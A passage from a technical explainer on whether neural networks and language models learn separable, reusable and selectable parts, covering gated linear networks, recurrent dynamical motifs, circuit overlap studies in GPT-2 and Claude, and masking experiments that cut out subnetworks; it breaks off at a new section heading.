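The main example has M groups of input neurons and M groups of output neurons. In each of the M² tasks, the network carries a signal from one input group to one output group, applying the same mapping every time. The network could send every task through one shared set of hidden weights or give each task its own path. Both arrangements can reach zero error.

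To see which one wins, suppose each layer has a single weight. On one task the path computes abc · x, where a, b and c are the input, hidden and output weights, and the right answer is s · x. If x² averages 1, gradient descent changes b in proportion to

ac(s − abc)

If all tasks are equally common, each contributes 1/M² of this amount to the average update. A hidden weight that serves all M² tasks therefore learns M² times as fast as one that serves a single task, when the other weights are equal. With M = 10, that is 100 times as fast. Shared input and output weights serve 10 tasks each, so they learn 10 times as fast as dedicated ones.

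These advantages compound because the rate at which each weight changes depends on the product of the other weights. If a network contains both kinds of path, their outputs add up, and all the paths learn from the same remaining error. The shared path removes most of that error first, so the dedicated paths stop growing while their weights are still small.

A shared path also helps with new combinations. It converts every input group into a common internal form that every output group can use, so an untrained pairing works as soon as the gates open it. Saxe and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with 100 transformations of the input and 100 of the output, and on small photographs, with 40 of each. In both tests, performance on untrained pairings became nearly perfect once training covered about 40% of the pairings. With fewer trained pairings, the shared path has a smaller advantage.

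The result also depends on small starting weights. Networks with large starting weights learned the trained pairings just as well, but they formed no shared internal representation and failed on the untrained pairings. This is what we would expect if sharing helps networks generalise, although the starting weights could have affected generalisation in other ways.

### What ReLU networks learn instead

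In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) applied this theory to networks that learn their own gates. A gated linear network can always imitate a ReLU network by copying every neuron's on-off pattern, but that would explain nothing, so they looked for the smallest set of patterns that reproduced the ReLU network's learning.

In the main task, the network receives an item and one of three contexts, and outputs the item's properties. Some properties apply in every context and others in only one. The ReLU network learned a common path that was always on and three other paths that were each on in two contexts. No neuron was specific to a single context, whereas an engineer might have built one module for the common properties and one for each context.

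Such paths can still give the right answers because their errors cancel. Suppose an item has a certain property only in context 1, so the output should be 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Four paths could achieve this as follows:

| Path | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common path | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Path for contexts 1 and 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | off |
| Path for contexts 1 and 3 | 1/3 | off | 1/3 |
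| Path for contexts 2 and 3 | off | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Jarvis and colleagues showed that this arrangement learns faster than any other available to a ReLU network with one hidden layer on this task. A path that is on in two contexts learns from more examples than a path that is on in one. The overlap grew with the number of contexts. With five contexts, each context path was on in four. Adding a second hidden layer didn't produce clean modules either. The first layer stayed on for every input, and the second used much the same overlapping paths.

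These networks have learned gates, because the context determines which paths are on. But they don't have a separable part for each context. In the example, removing the path for contexts 1 and 2 would spoil the answer in both. Whether the paths count as reused is also debatable. The path for contexts 1 and 2 adds the same 1/3 in both, but this helps build the answer in context 1 and helps cancel an error in context 2.

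The architecture partly explains the result, because a ReLU neuron uses the same weights to determine whether it is on and what it passes forward. This limits the gates that a single layer can form. Csordás and colleagues suspected a similar conflict between routing and computation. However, the task is very small, and the method is informative only when a few patterns can describe the whole network.

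### Fast gates and blocks of tasks

If gates have their own parameters, training can produce cleaner modules. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, studied a network whose output is

y = Σₚ cₚ Wₚ x

Each module is a weight matrix Wₚ, and the number cₚ is its gate. The network learned two tasks in alternating blocks, without any signal to indicate which task was current or when it changed. Gradient descent adjusted both the modules and the gates:

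τ_w dWₚ/dt = cₚ (y* − y) xᵀ

τ_c dcₚ/dt = (Wₚx) · (y* − y) − ∂R/∂cₚ

Here y* is the correct answer, and the right-hand sides are averages over inputs. The penalty R discourages negative gates and keeps the total size of the gates near 1. A smaller τ means faster learning. In the main experiment, τ_c was 0.03 and τ_w was 1.3, so the gates could change much faster than the modules.

The two rules reinforce each other. A module learns in proportion to its gate, so if the gates are 0.9 and 0.1, the current task changes one module nine times as much as the other. A gate opens when its module's output would reduce the error. Suppose each module already does one task, the two outputs are at right angles with length 1, and the task switches from the first to the second. The error is now the second module's output minus the first's. The error's dot product is −1 with the first output and +1 with the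 second, so the first gate closes and the second opens.

Early in training the modules were weak and unspecialised, so the gates barely responded, and the network overwrote both modules in every block. After several task switches, each module matched one task, and the network adapted mainly by changing its gates. Without the penalty and the faster gates, the network kept overwriting what it had learned.

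Speed matters because the old module receives misleading updates until its gate closes. Sandbrink and colleagues solved an idealised case in which specialisation starts at 1 and reaches its lowest point, when the two gates are equal, at

√(1 − τ_c / 2τ_w)

With equal speeds, specialisation drops to 0.71 during the switch. With the speeds in the main experiment, it only drops to 0.994.

Longer blocks produced more specialised modules, even when the total training time was the same. Once the gates have switched, most of the updates go to the module for the current task, so the other module keeps what it learned in earlier blocks.

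The modules also helped the network learn new tasks. After training on A, B and C, it quickly learned A + B, A + C and B + C, while the version without the penalty did not. Sandbrink and colleagues also obtained gate-like behaviour in an ordinary two-layer linear network by making its second layer learn faster and penalising its weights. In a small image classifier that switched between two ways of labelling digits, the gated version soon recovered its accuracy after each switch. They describe the classifier experiment as a limited proof of concept.

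These gates are parameters that change in response to errors, so the network can switch only after it receives correct answers. The library hypothesis needs a different kind of gate. In a trained language model with fixed weights, the gate must be a signal that the model computes from the text.

### Recurrent networks that reuse dynamics

Recurrent networks can respond to a signal that specifies the task while their weights stay fixed. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained recurrent networks on up to 15 tasks from neuroscience. A separate input specified the task throughout each trial. In one task, the network received a direction, stored it through a delay, and then output it. In another, it had to output the opposite direction.

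A recurrent network's activations can change over time even when its input is constant. A fixed point is a pattern of activations that, once reached, no longer changes. The networks stored a direction with a ring of stable fixed points, one for each direction. Driscoll and colleagues call recurring patterns like this ring dynamical motifs. To check whether the two tasks used the same ring, they changed the task input from one task to the other in small steps and tracked the fixed points, and the ring persisted throughout. Before the delay, the task input determined which of two stable points the activations moved towards. From the delay onwards, both tasks used the same ring.

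Changing the task input while the stimulus stays the same changes what the network computes, so the task input acts as a selector. The researchers supplied this input, but the network had to learn how to respond to it. Networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, also shared motifs, so the sharing didn't result from limited capacity.

In networks whose units could only have positive activations, a cluster of units implemented each motif. Removing a cluster affected only the tasks that relied on its motif, according to The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills*. Networks that had already learned relevant motifs reused them to learn a new task quickly, while networks that hadn't learned them had trouble and gave variable results.

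This is good evidence for separability, reuse and selection in the same network. Csordás and colleagues, by contrast, found duplicate adders, but the conditions here were more favourable. These networks performed one task at a time, received a clear label for it, and were trained with penalties on both weights and activity. The tasks were also built from a small set of common elements, such as memory and delayed response.

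*Compositional Meta-Learning Through Probabilistic Task Inference* (Bakermans, Tano and colleagues, 2025) removed the label but built in the division into modules. At each step, a recurrent gating network selects one of several modules, which are smaller recurrent networks, to produce the output. In one experiment, every task applied three operations in sequence, each shifting the entries of a six-number list by some number of places. Each operation lasted three, four or five steps, depending on the size of the shift. The modules learned the six shifts, and the gating network learned how long each one lasted.

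To solve a new task, the system tests many possible sequences of modules and drops those that predict the right answers poorly. It solved new tasks from one example without any change to its weights, even when it was given the right answer at only a few steps. It also solved tasks four times as long as those in training.

For comparison, an ordinary recurrent network with task labels learned the training tasks but did poorly on new ones. A version with modules but no learned gating network could solve new tasks when it saw the right answer at every step, but failed when answers were sparse. So the modules made recombination possible, and the gating network narrowed the search for the right sequence. However, Bakermans and colleagues designed the system to run exactly one module at a time, just as their tasks applied one operation at a time. The results show what a network can do with a suitable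 structure, but they don't show that training would create it.

### When do new combinations work?

A network can learn to combine modules after seeing only some of their combinations. In *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally* (2023), Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues studied a student network that learns from a modular teacher network, where each task uses a few of the teacher's modules. They proved that, with unlimited data and zero training error, the student can generalise to any combination after training on a number of combinations that grows linearly with the number of modules. With 20 modules, there are 190 possible pairs, but training on the order of 20 could be enough.

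Sandbrink and colleagues note that the combinations must also be connected. Training on modules 1 and 2 together, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, links all four. Training only on the pairs 1 and 2, and 3 and 4, leaves two separate groups, which the student could learn in incompatible forms.

The proof guarantees only that the student recovers the teacher's modules up to a linear transformation. Instead of modules A and B, the student might learn A + B and A − B, and removing either one would damage both A and B. A network can therefore generalise to new combinations of modules even if researchers can't remove one module without damaging others.

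Training may need a further pressure to produce separable parts. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained networks to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. The ideal network would have four separate channels. Ordinary training mixed the channels, as did training with a penalty on the squared weights, which has the same effect as weight decay.

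A small example shows why weight decay doesn't help separate signals. Two linear neurons could carry x₁ and x₂ separately, using two weights of 1, or carry the mixtures (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, using four weights of size 1/√2. The squared weights add up to 2 in both cases, and the next layer can unmix the signals without increasing its own sum of squared weights.

Separate channels did appear when Qian and colleagues added noise that grew with each neuron's activity. A mixed network relies on the effects of irrelevant inputs cancelling out, and noise makes the cancellation inexact. They got the same result without noise by adding the penalty

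Σ Wᵢⱼ² hⱼ²

where hⱼ is the activity of neuron j, Wᵢⱼ is its weight to neuron i in the next layer, and the sum covers every connection. The effect depended on the type of neuron. In a linear network, noise of this kind left the channels mixed, and neurons whose output levels off for large inputs produced less separation than ReLU neurons. Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off neurons during training, also produced separate channels.

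Separation needed a lot of data because a network can learn that an output does not depend on an input only if it has examples close enough together to show the effect of each input. Qian and colleagues estimate that the number of examples needed grows roughly as D · mᴰ for D inputs, where m is the number needed along each input. If m were 10, four inputs would take about 40,000 examples and eight would take about 800 million.

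They then tested whether modular networks generalise better, but they built the channels into the architecture. The networks learned a bell-shaped function of x₁ and x₂ from points where the two had the same sign, and were tested on points where the signs differed. In most runs, the network with separate channels for x₁ and x₂ did about as well on the new points as on the old, while a fully connected network did much worse. In two or three runs out of 20, however, the modular network learned a different function that fitted the training points but failed on the new ones.

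This supports the claim that a suitable division into parts can improve generalisation. The test didn't include the networks that learned their own channels, so it doesn't show that the penalty leads to the same benefit. Both channels also run on every input, so the benefit here doesn't come from gates.

### Do these conditions hold for language models?

All of these studies used tasks that researchers built from a few common parts. Text probably has some of this structure, since the same grammar and arithmetic appear in many kinds of documents. The combinations of parts in text may also overlap enough to be connected. But nobody has a list of the modules behind ordinary text, so both conditions are hard to check.

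The order of the data matters less when a network has another way to identify the current task. Sandbrink and colleagues' network had no other way, so it needed blocks of a single task. Driscoll and colleagues' networks received a task label, and they reused motifs across tasks even when batches of different tasks alternated. Language model pretraining usually mixes documents from many sources, so there are no long blocks. Within a document, though, the task often stays the same for hundreds of tokens, and a prompt may name it. A model could compute its own task label from this text, and function vectors suggest that some models do.

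Penalties on connections correspond less closely to how language models are trained. Language models usually train with weight decay, which didn't separate the channels in Qian and colleagues' networks. Dropout did, but many recent language models use little or none. None of these studies shows whether the starting weights of a large transformer are small enough for shared paths to learn fastest.

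Transformers only partly limit their gates. Attention weights have limits much like those on Sandbrink and colleagues' gates, but they select positions in the text instead of modules, and the gates in gated linear units have no upper limit. Stronger limits might help, since Schug and colleagues improved small transformers with a change that included normalising attention weights across heads. Mixture-of-experts models go further and have a built-in router.

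*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) applies similar theory to reasoning in language models. It gives sufficient conditions for training to recover both the skills behind a set of examples and the routing between them. This isn't evidence that ordinary training meets those conditions.

The training of most language models seems closer to the experiments of Jarvis and colleagues than to those that produced clean modules. The input indicates the context, but little in training discourages overlapping paths. If the same pressures operate at a larger scale, we should expect language models to have few parts that serve only one task and many that serve overlapping groups of tasks.

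## Do language models use the same components for different tasks?

Language models use many of the same components for different tasks, but this overlap is limited evidence of reuse because some components matter to almost everything a model does, and one component can do different jobs in different tasks. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers intervened on the same component in two contexts and found the same effect in both.

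### Swapping activations between prompts

Researchers usually find the circuit for a task by activation patching, which replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another. The two prompts differ in a detail that changes the answer:

- Prompt A: "Matthew and Robert went to school. Robert gave a ring to" (answer: Matthew)
- Prompt B: "Matthew and Robert went to school. Matthew gave a ring to" (answer: Robert)

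The researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves every component's output. They then run prompt B again, but replace one attention head's output with the one saved from prompt A, and let the rest of the model continue as usual. If d is the model's score for "Matthew" minus its score for "Robert", the head's effect is

(d with the patch − d on prompt B) / (d on prompt A − d on prompt B)

For example, if d is 4 on prompt A, −4 on prompt B and −2 with the patch, the head moves the model a quarter of the way from B's answer to A's. Patching is better than ablation at finding the components that carry the relevant information, because it changes only what differs between the prompts, while ablation removes everything a component contributes, including its effect on grammar and word order.

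A patched head may affect the answer directly or by changing what later heads do. Path patching separates these effects. The researcher patches the head, holds every later component except one chosen receiver at its value for prompt B, and measures how the change in the receiver alters the answer. The researcher can build a circuit by starting with the heads that affect the answer directly and working backwards.

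### Names and coloured objects

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, used path patching to compare two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, an early language model from OpenAI. One was indirect object identification, the task in the prompts above. GPT-2 Medium prefers the right name every time, in roughly three steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "Robert" has appeared twice.
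2. Inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it makes later heads attend less to "Robert".
3. These later heads, known as mover heads, copy the name they attend to, which is now "Matthew".

Another head, the negative mover, attends to the repeated name and lowers its score directly.

In the other task, the prompt describes three objects of different colours and ends with a question about the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Medium always answers with one of the three colours, but it gets the right one only 49.6% of the time. The circuit again detects a repetition, this time of the object in the question, and ends with mover heads that copy a word. The main difference is in the middle, where content gatherer heads direct the mover heads towards the right word, replacing the inhibition heads that direct them away from the wrong one. When Merullo and colleagues prevented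 the model from using the content gatherer heads to read the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what guessing among the three colours would give.

The circuit for names has 29 heads and the circuit for colours has 28. They share 25, which is 78% of the 32 heads that appear in either circuit. Two random selections of the same sizes from the model's 384 heads would share about two. Not all circuits overlap this much. Merullo and colleagues point out that in the smaller GPT-2, the circuit for choosing a later year shares essentially no heads with the one for indirect objects.

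Merullo and colleagues then tested whether the shared heads worked the same way on both tasks. The inhibition heads are active on the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. When they forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover raised it to 78.1%.

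The increase in accuracy is only limited evidence of reuse, because the researchers supplied the information about which colours were wrong. The negative mover lowers the score of any word it attends to, so it was bound to help. The changes in the mover heads are better evidence, since the researchers did not alter those heads directly. On questions that the model already got right, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by an average of 8.7%, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The connection from inhibition heads to mover heads therefore works similarly for names and colours.

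This connection also resembles a gate, because the inhibition signal reduces the copying of a word that is still in the prompt. But the model did not set the signal correctly for colours on its own. Merullo and colleagues speculate that information about which object the question is about reaches the end of the prompt too late for the inhibition heads to use. If so, a model can have a suitable component but be unable to use it, because the signal that should direct it forms in a later layer.

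The induction heads in both circuits are the clearest simple case of reuse. When a word appears for the second time, an induction head attends to the word that followed it the first time and raises that word's score. If a text mentions "Anna Petrov" and later "Anna", the head raises the score of "Petrov" as the next word. This can work even for names that never appeared together in training, so the head does not depend on a stored list of pairs. The same operation helps with many tasks, including learning from examples in a prompt.

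Attention heads may be easier to share across tasks than the adders studied by Csordás and colleagues, because a head already applies the same matrix at every position. The model only has to learn which positions the head should attend to.

### Numerals, number words and months

Lan and Barez (2023), in *Interpreting Shared Circuits for Ordered Sequence Prediction in a Large Language Model*, compared three tasks that are more alike. GPT-2 Small had to continue sequences of numerals, number words or months that appeared within ordinary phrases. For example, a prompt might list people born in February, March and April, so that the next person's month should be May. Lan and Barez removed components one at a time and kept those without which performance fell below 80% of the intact model's. Performance here is the score of the right answer minus the score of the last item in the sequence. They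 then tested each circuit on all three tasks, along with the circuit for indirect objects:

| Circuit kept | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Indirect objects | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The circuit for indirect objects fails on every sequence task, so the sequence circuits share something that an arbitrary circuit lacks. But the circuit for months does poorly on numerals and number words, so the sequence circuits are not interchangeable. The circuits for numerals and number words do better on months than the intact model does, perhaps because some of the removed components make the right answer less likely.

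Four heads were important to all three tasks. Removing any one of them from a circuit lowered performance by 28% to 79%. However, importance to several tasks is not enough to establish reuse. One of the four heads detects repeated words in general, and the prompts contain many repeated words, so this head would matter whether or not the model had a shared procedure for continuing sequences.

Another of the four, head 9.1, does seem to move one step along a sequence. Lan and Barez examined its output for particular inputs and found that it usually favoured a later number when given a numeral or number word. Given "August", however, it favoured words such as "eighth" and "ninth" instead of "September". The head could still be doing a single job, working with an item's rank, while another component turns ranks into months. The MLP block in the same layer is a likely candidate, because the right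 answer usually emerges only after that block. But head 9.1 could also do different jobs for numbers and months, and its presence in all three circuits doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Addition in a journal citation

Lindsey and colleagues found a more specific case of reuse in the same study that identified the gate for known names. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel pathways. One estimates that the sum is near 92, the other determines that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. The second pathway depends on a feature that responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, much like an entry in a memorised addition table.

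Lindsey and colleagues found this feature active in many texts that did not look like arithmetic problems. One was an old table of astronomical measurements. A measurement had started at 6 minutes past the hour, earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model had to predict when this one would end. The feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995.

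To test whether the feature helped produce the year, the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that both end in 9. The model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit of the sum. This is close to an ideal test of reuse, because they identified the feature in a simple sum and changed it in a citation.

The model must also determine that it should add and which numbers to use. Lindsey and colleagues do not know how it does this across such varied texts. One clue comes from the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which the model completes with 27. The features for 4 + 5 normally make the model more likely to answer "9". Here they also pass the 9 to features that multiply it by 3, and features that represent the type of expression seem to favour this second use. If that is right, the expression features help select how the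 model uses the result. However, this account comes from tracing connections between features, and the researchers would need to change the expression features to establish that they act as a gate.

The examples are also a biased sample, because Lindsey and colleagues chose to present successes, and their tracing method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The study shows that a model can reuse an addition feature in unrelated contexts, but not how often it does.

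### The same features in different languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They grouped the 27 important features that seemed independent of language and found that 20 were active for all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified circuit for every language, so the circuits were similar but not the same.

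They then changed three parts of the calculation separately:

- Replacing the features for antonyms with features for synonyms made the model give a synonym of "small".
- Replacing the features for small size with features for heat made it give the opposite of "hot".
- Replacing the features that identify the language made it give the opposite of "small" in another language.

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts, but they also worked in French and Chinese, and the model answered in the language of the prompt. This is good evidence that the model uses the same features for the same purpose across languages. The antonym features also act as a selector, because replacing them changes the operation but not the word. As with the gate for known names, the intervention had to be unnaturally strong, and the change to synonyms took effect at about four times the features' normal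 activity.

Lindsey and colleagues also found sharing beyond these prompts by comparing paragraphs with their translations. They measured overlap as the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in either, with unrelated paragraphs in the same pairs of languages as a baseline. Overlap was highest in the middle layers and low at the beginning and end of the model, where it handles the words of a particular language. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

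*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports a similar shared space in the middle layers of other models, whether or not English dominated their training data. It attributes weaker performance in other languages partly to early layers having to reassemble words that the tokeniser has split, and partly to weak features in late layers.

The features in both studies belong to a second network that approximates the original model's MLP blocks. A single shared feature may represent the combined activity of many neurons, and those neurons could differ somewhat between languages. These results are therefore stronger evidence that models reuse a function than that they reuse a particular set of neurons.

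### Six tasks in five models

The studies of GPT-2 compared tasks that the researchers expected to be similar. Li and Subramani tested six tasks, some of them unrelated, on five models with up to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard sets of school science questions.

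Patching hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one would take too long, so they estimated the effects. If a part has activation a on the original prompt x and a′ on the altered prompt x′, its estimated effect is

(a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

where L is the log-probability of the right answer and ∂L/∂a measures how sensitive L is to small changes in a. A model can compute these sensitivities for all its parts at once. But a small change may have no effect even when a large one would, so one of the two methods, EAP-IG, averages the sensitivity over five points between the prompts. The other, RelP, calculates it by modified rules that treat some quantities, such as the attention pattern, as fixed.

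For each of 1,000 examples of a task, Li and Subramani kept the 10% of parts with the highest scores. The task's circuit, S, then consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these examples. To measure how consistent the circuit was, they averaged

|S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

over the examples, where Cᵢ is the set of parts kept for example i. If an addition problem had 70 parts and 62 of them were in the addition circuit, the value would be 88.6%. Li and Subramani call this measure "reuse", but it compares examples of a single task, so "recurrence" is a clearer name for it here. They measured reuse across tasks separately, through overlap and the specificity gap.

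| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median recurrence within a task | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of components are similar across examples of the same task but barely specific to that task. Under EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit does only 0.7 points more harm than removing another task's. Circuits made of neurons are more task-specific but less similar across examples. Removing a task's own neurons does much more harm than removing another task's, but those neurons cover only about 4% of what the model uses on a typical example.

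The pattern also held when Li and Subramani set the removed parts to their average values instead of zero. The gaps were 1.6 and 6.9 points for components, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

The circuit found for a task, such as addition, depended heavily on the method used to find it. Li and Subramani measured similarity with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared parts by the number that appear in either circuit. For components, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average index of 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average of 0.56. If each circuit had 70 components, the two methods' circuits for one task would share about 26 of them, and EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks would share about 50.

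### Why overlap does not show a shared function

In Gemma 2 2B, unrelated tasks can end up with nearly the same circuit. The model has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit made of the top 10% of components has 24. On a typical addition problem, almost all of the 24 components EAP-IG selected were MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, so such circuits overlap heavily whatever the tasks are. Removing such a circuit also removes most of the model's MLP computation, so harm to other tasks is expected. The tasks may still rely on different neurons among the 9,216 in each block, or use the same neurons to represent different things.

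Some shared components may also do work that every task needs. In Llama 3.2 3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components that belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of the model's total, and three were attention heads. One head attended 7.9 times as much to the marker at the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt, which heads often do when they contribute little. The other two attended to the words that mattered for each task.

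The model could be reusing those two heads to find relevant words, and Li and Subramani acknowledge that models may develop such general operations because they help with generalisation. But this would explain little about how the model adds or answers science questions. Li and Subramani also did not establish what the 14 MLP blocks do, and these make up most of the shared set.

Li and Subramani then looked for task-specific components outside the shared set. For each pair of tasks, they removed the components found in both circuits and, separately, those found in only one. They counted a component only if it appeared in every example's circuit. Removing the shared components did the most harm on every task but addition, and removing the components exclusive to one task usually hurt other tasks at least as much as that task. However, removing the components exclusive to addition eliminated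 95% of the model's accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on other tasks, so at least one task has fairly separable components.

Merullo and colleagues found a similar result that is harder to explain by shared infrastructure, because they left MLP blocks out of their circuits and their intervention showed that the inhibition and mover heads interact similarly in both tasks. The intervention is much stronger evidence of reuse than the 78% overlap.

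Low recurrence among neurons does not rule out reuse either, because a model can use a narrow component in many contexts even if most examples of any one task don't need it. For example, Claude uses a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 in equations, tables and citations, but this feature would be useful in only about 2% of random addition problems. A circuit that includes only components appearing in at least half the examples would therefore leave it out.

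The neurons that recur within a task may sometimes reflect the wording of its prompts more than the computation. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments on Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features, which were about as specific as neurons and recurred only slightly more. In the indirect object task, 256 features appeared in at least half the examples, but removing all of them left the model's accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own most important features made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary between examples.

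Addition was again an exception. Its recurrence rose from 4% with neurons to 41% with features, so a better choice of parts may reveal more consistent circuits for some tasks. Li and Subramani did not test larger models or tasks with several steps.

Li and Subramani studied OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developers released copies from throughout its training. They found that the components used for different examples of the same task were most similar within the first 32 billion tokens of training and became less similar afterwards. If training gradually merged narrow circuits into general ones, we might expect the similarity to increase instead. This is only weak evidence against merging, because the model performed at about chance on the tasks for most of training.

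### A shared format for results

A model could also share results between tasks without sharing the operations that produce or use them. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic proposed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude models keep a small set of representations in a common format that many circuits can read and write. They borrowed the idea from a theory of the brain in which specialised processes broadcast information through a shared workspace.

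To find these representations, the researchers measured how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects its final value at the same and later positions. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer and h_final is its value at the last layer. Combining J with the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Adding a token's direction to the stream makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token at some point. The researchers found that no more than about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at a time, and that together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

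These directions have a large effect on what the model can report. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had silently chosen soccer as its sport, replacing the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" made it answer "Rugby". The researchers also split the model's representations of various concepts into the part these directions capture and the remainder. Swapping the captured part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, which held about 93% of the variation, did so in only 5%, even though both changes were equally large.

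This shows that the directions matter to reporting, but reporting is only one use of a concept. As evidence for many uses, the researchers report that these directions interact with the weights of earlier and later components more broadly than other directions do, as we would expect of a format that many circuits share. However, the method picks out directions that affect the output across many contexts, so it may favour widely used ones. Finding out which components use a direction for a given task also requires an intervention, because the weights show only which components could respond to it.

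If the proposal is right, the sharing resembles that of the curve detectors in InceptionV1, where many later computations use the same result. The sharing does not require those computations to be separable. The researchers say a transformer has no obviously separate input processors like those in the brain theory. Much of the model's work also seems to bypass the shared format. When that format is suppressed, a model can still write fluently and interpret its input, but it struggles with more complex reasoning.

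The task affects what enters this shared format. In one experiment, the model read a passage whose next word should be an adjective. When the model was asked which part of speech came next, the direction for "adjective" became prominent as it read the passage. When the model only had to supply the next word, the direction did not become prominent, but the model still chose an adjective. It therefore used the information in both cases but made it available in the shared format only when the question required it. This is a kind of selection, but of information rather than whole circuits, and the experiment did not identify the signal responsible.

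## Can circuits be cut out and recombined?

Some subnetworks still do their job after researchers cut them out of a trained network, and researchers can combine them to do tasks that none could do alone. This is good evidence that some parts are separable, but weaker evidence that the network itself reuses or selects those parts, because in most of these experiments the researchers decide how the parts fit together.

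### Learning a mask

Trying every possible pattern of kept and removed weights would take forever, so Csordás and colleagues turn the search for a mask into ordinary training. They give each frozen weight i an adjustable number lᵢ, which sets the probability of keeping that weight:

P(keep weight i) = 1 / (1 + e^(−lᵢ))

Every weight starts with a probability of 0.9. At each step, they sample masks, run the masked network on the chosen task, and adjust the numbers lᵢ to reduce

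task loss + α Σᵢ lᵢ

The second term pushes every weight towards removal, so a weight tends to remain only if it is needed for the task. A yes-or-no choice has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in lᵢ usually leaves the choice the same, so they calculate the gradient as if the choice varied smoothly with lᵢ. At the end, they keep the weights whose probability is above 0.5. They avoid fractional masks because these would rescale the weights and might change what the network computes.

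If α is too small, the mask keeps weights the task doesn't need, and separate circuits look shared. The mask discards weights the task needs if α is too large. Csordás and colleagues increase α on the full task until accuracy starts to fall, then reduce it slightly.

Researchers can use a mask to run two tests that are stricter than measuring overlap. They can run the subnetwork alone to check that it still does its task, and they can invert the mask to remove only that subnetwork and check that other abilities survive. In language models, removing a circuit made of whole components often damages other abilities.

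### Specialised weights, little reuse

The two tests can disagree. In the experiment where networks learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers, Csordás and colleagues found these accuracies for the feedforward network:

| Weights in use | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Addition weights only | 100% | 0% |
| Everything except the addition weights | 13% | 69% |
| Multiplication weights only | 1% | 100% |
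| Everything except the multiplication weights | 20% | 17% |

The addition and multiplication subnetworks are only partly separate. Each works alone and does only its own operation, but removing the multiplication weights also ruins addition. Multiplication used about 3.8 times as many weights as addition, and the two operations shared many weights in the input and output layers. In the LSTM, removing either set of weights left accuracy on both operations at 6% or below.

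By contrast, when networks had to compute a + b and c + d, removing the weights for one sum left the other mostly intact. So these networks separated two copies of the same operation better than two different operations. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on whether tasks use the same inputs and outputs than on whether they need the same computation.

The researchers checked whether their method would detect a shared adder. After training a feedforward network on both sums, they copied one pair's input and output weights over the other's, so the hidden layers received both pairs in the same form. The masks then showed almost complete sharing in those layers. One set of hidden weights could therefore compute both sums, but training hadn't produced that arrangement.

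They also looked for reuse in an LSTM and a transformer that translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They trained each network on all kinds of commands, then trained a mask on a smaller set in which "jump" appeared only by itself and other verbs appeared in combinations. If the network had a general rule for "twice", the weights that handle the other verbs should also handle "jump twice". But both masked networks did much worse on combinations with "jump". In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the "jump" action. The network apparently used extra weights to recognise when particular combinations call for that action.

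### Subroutines within one task

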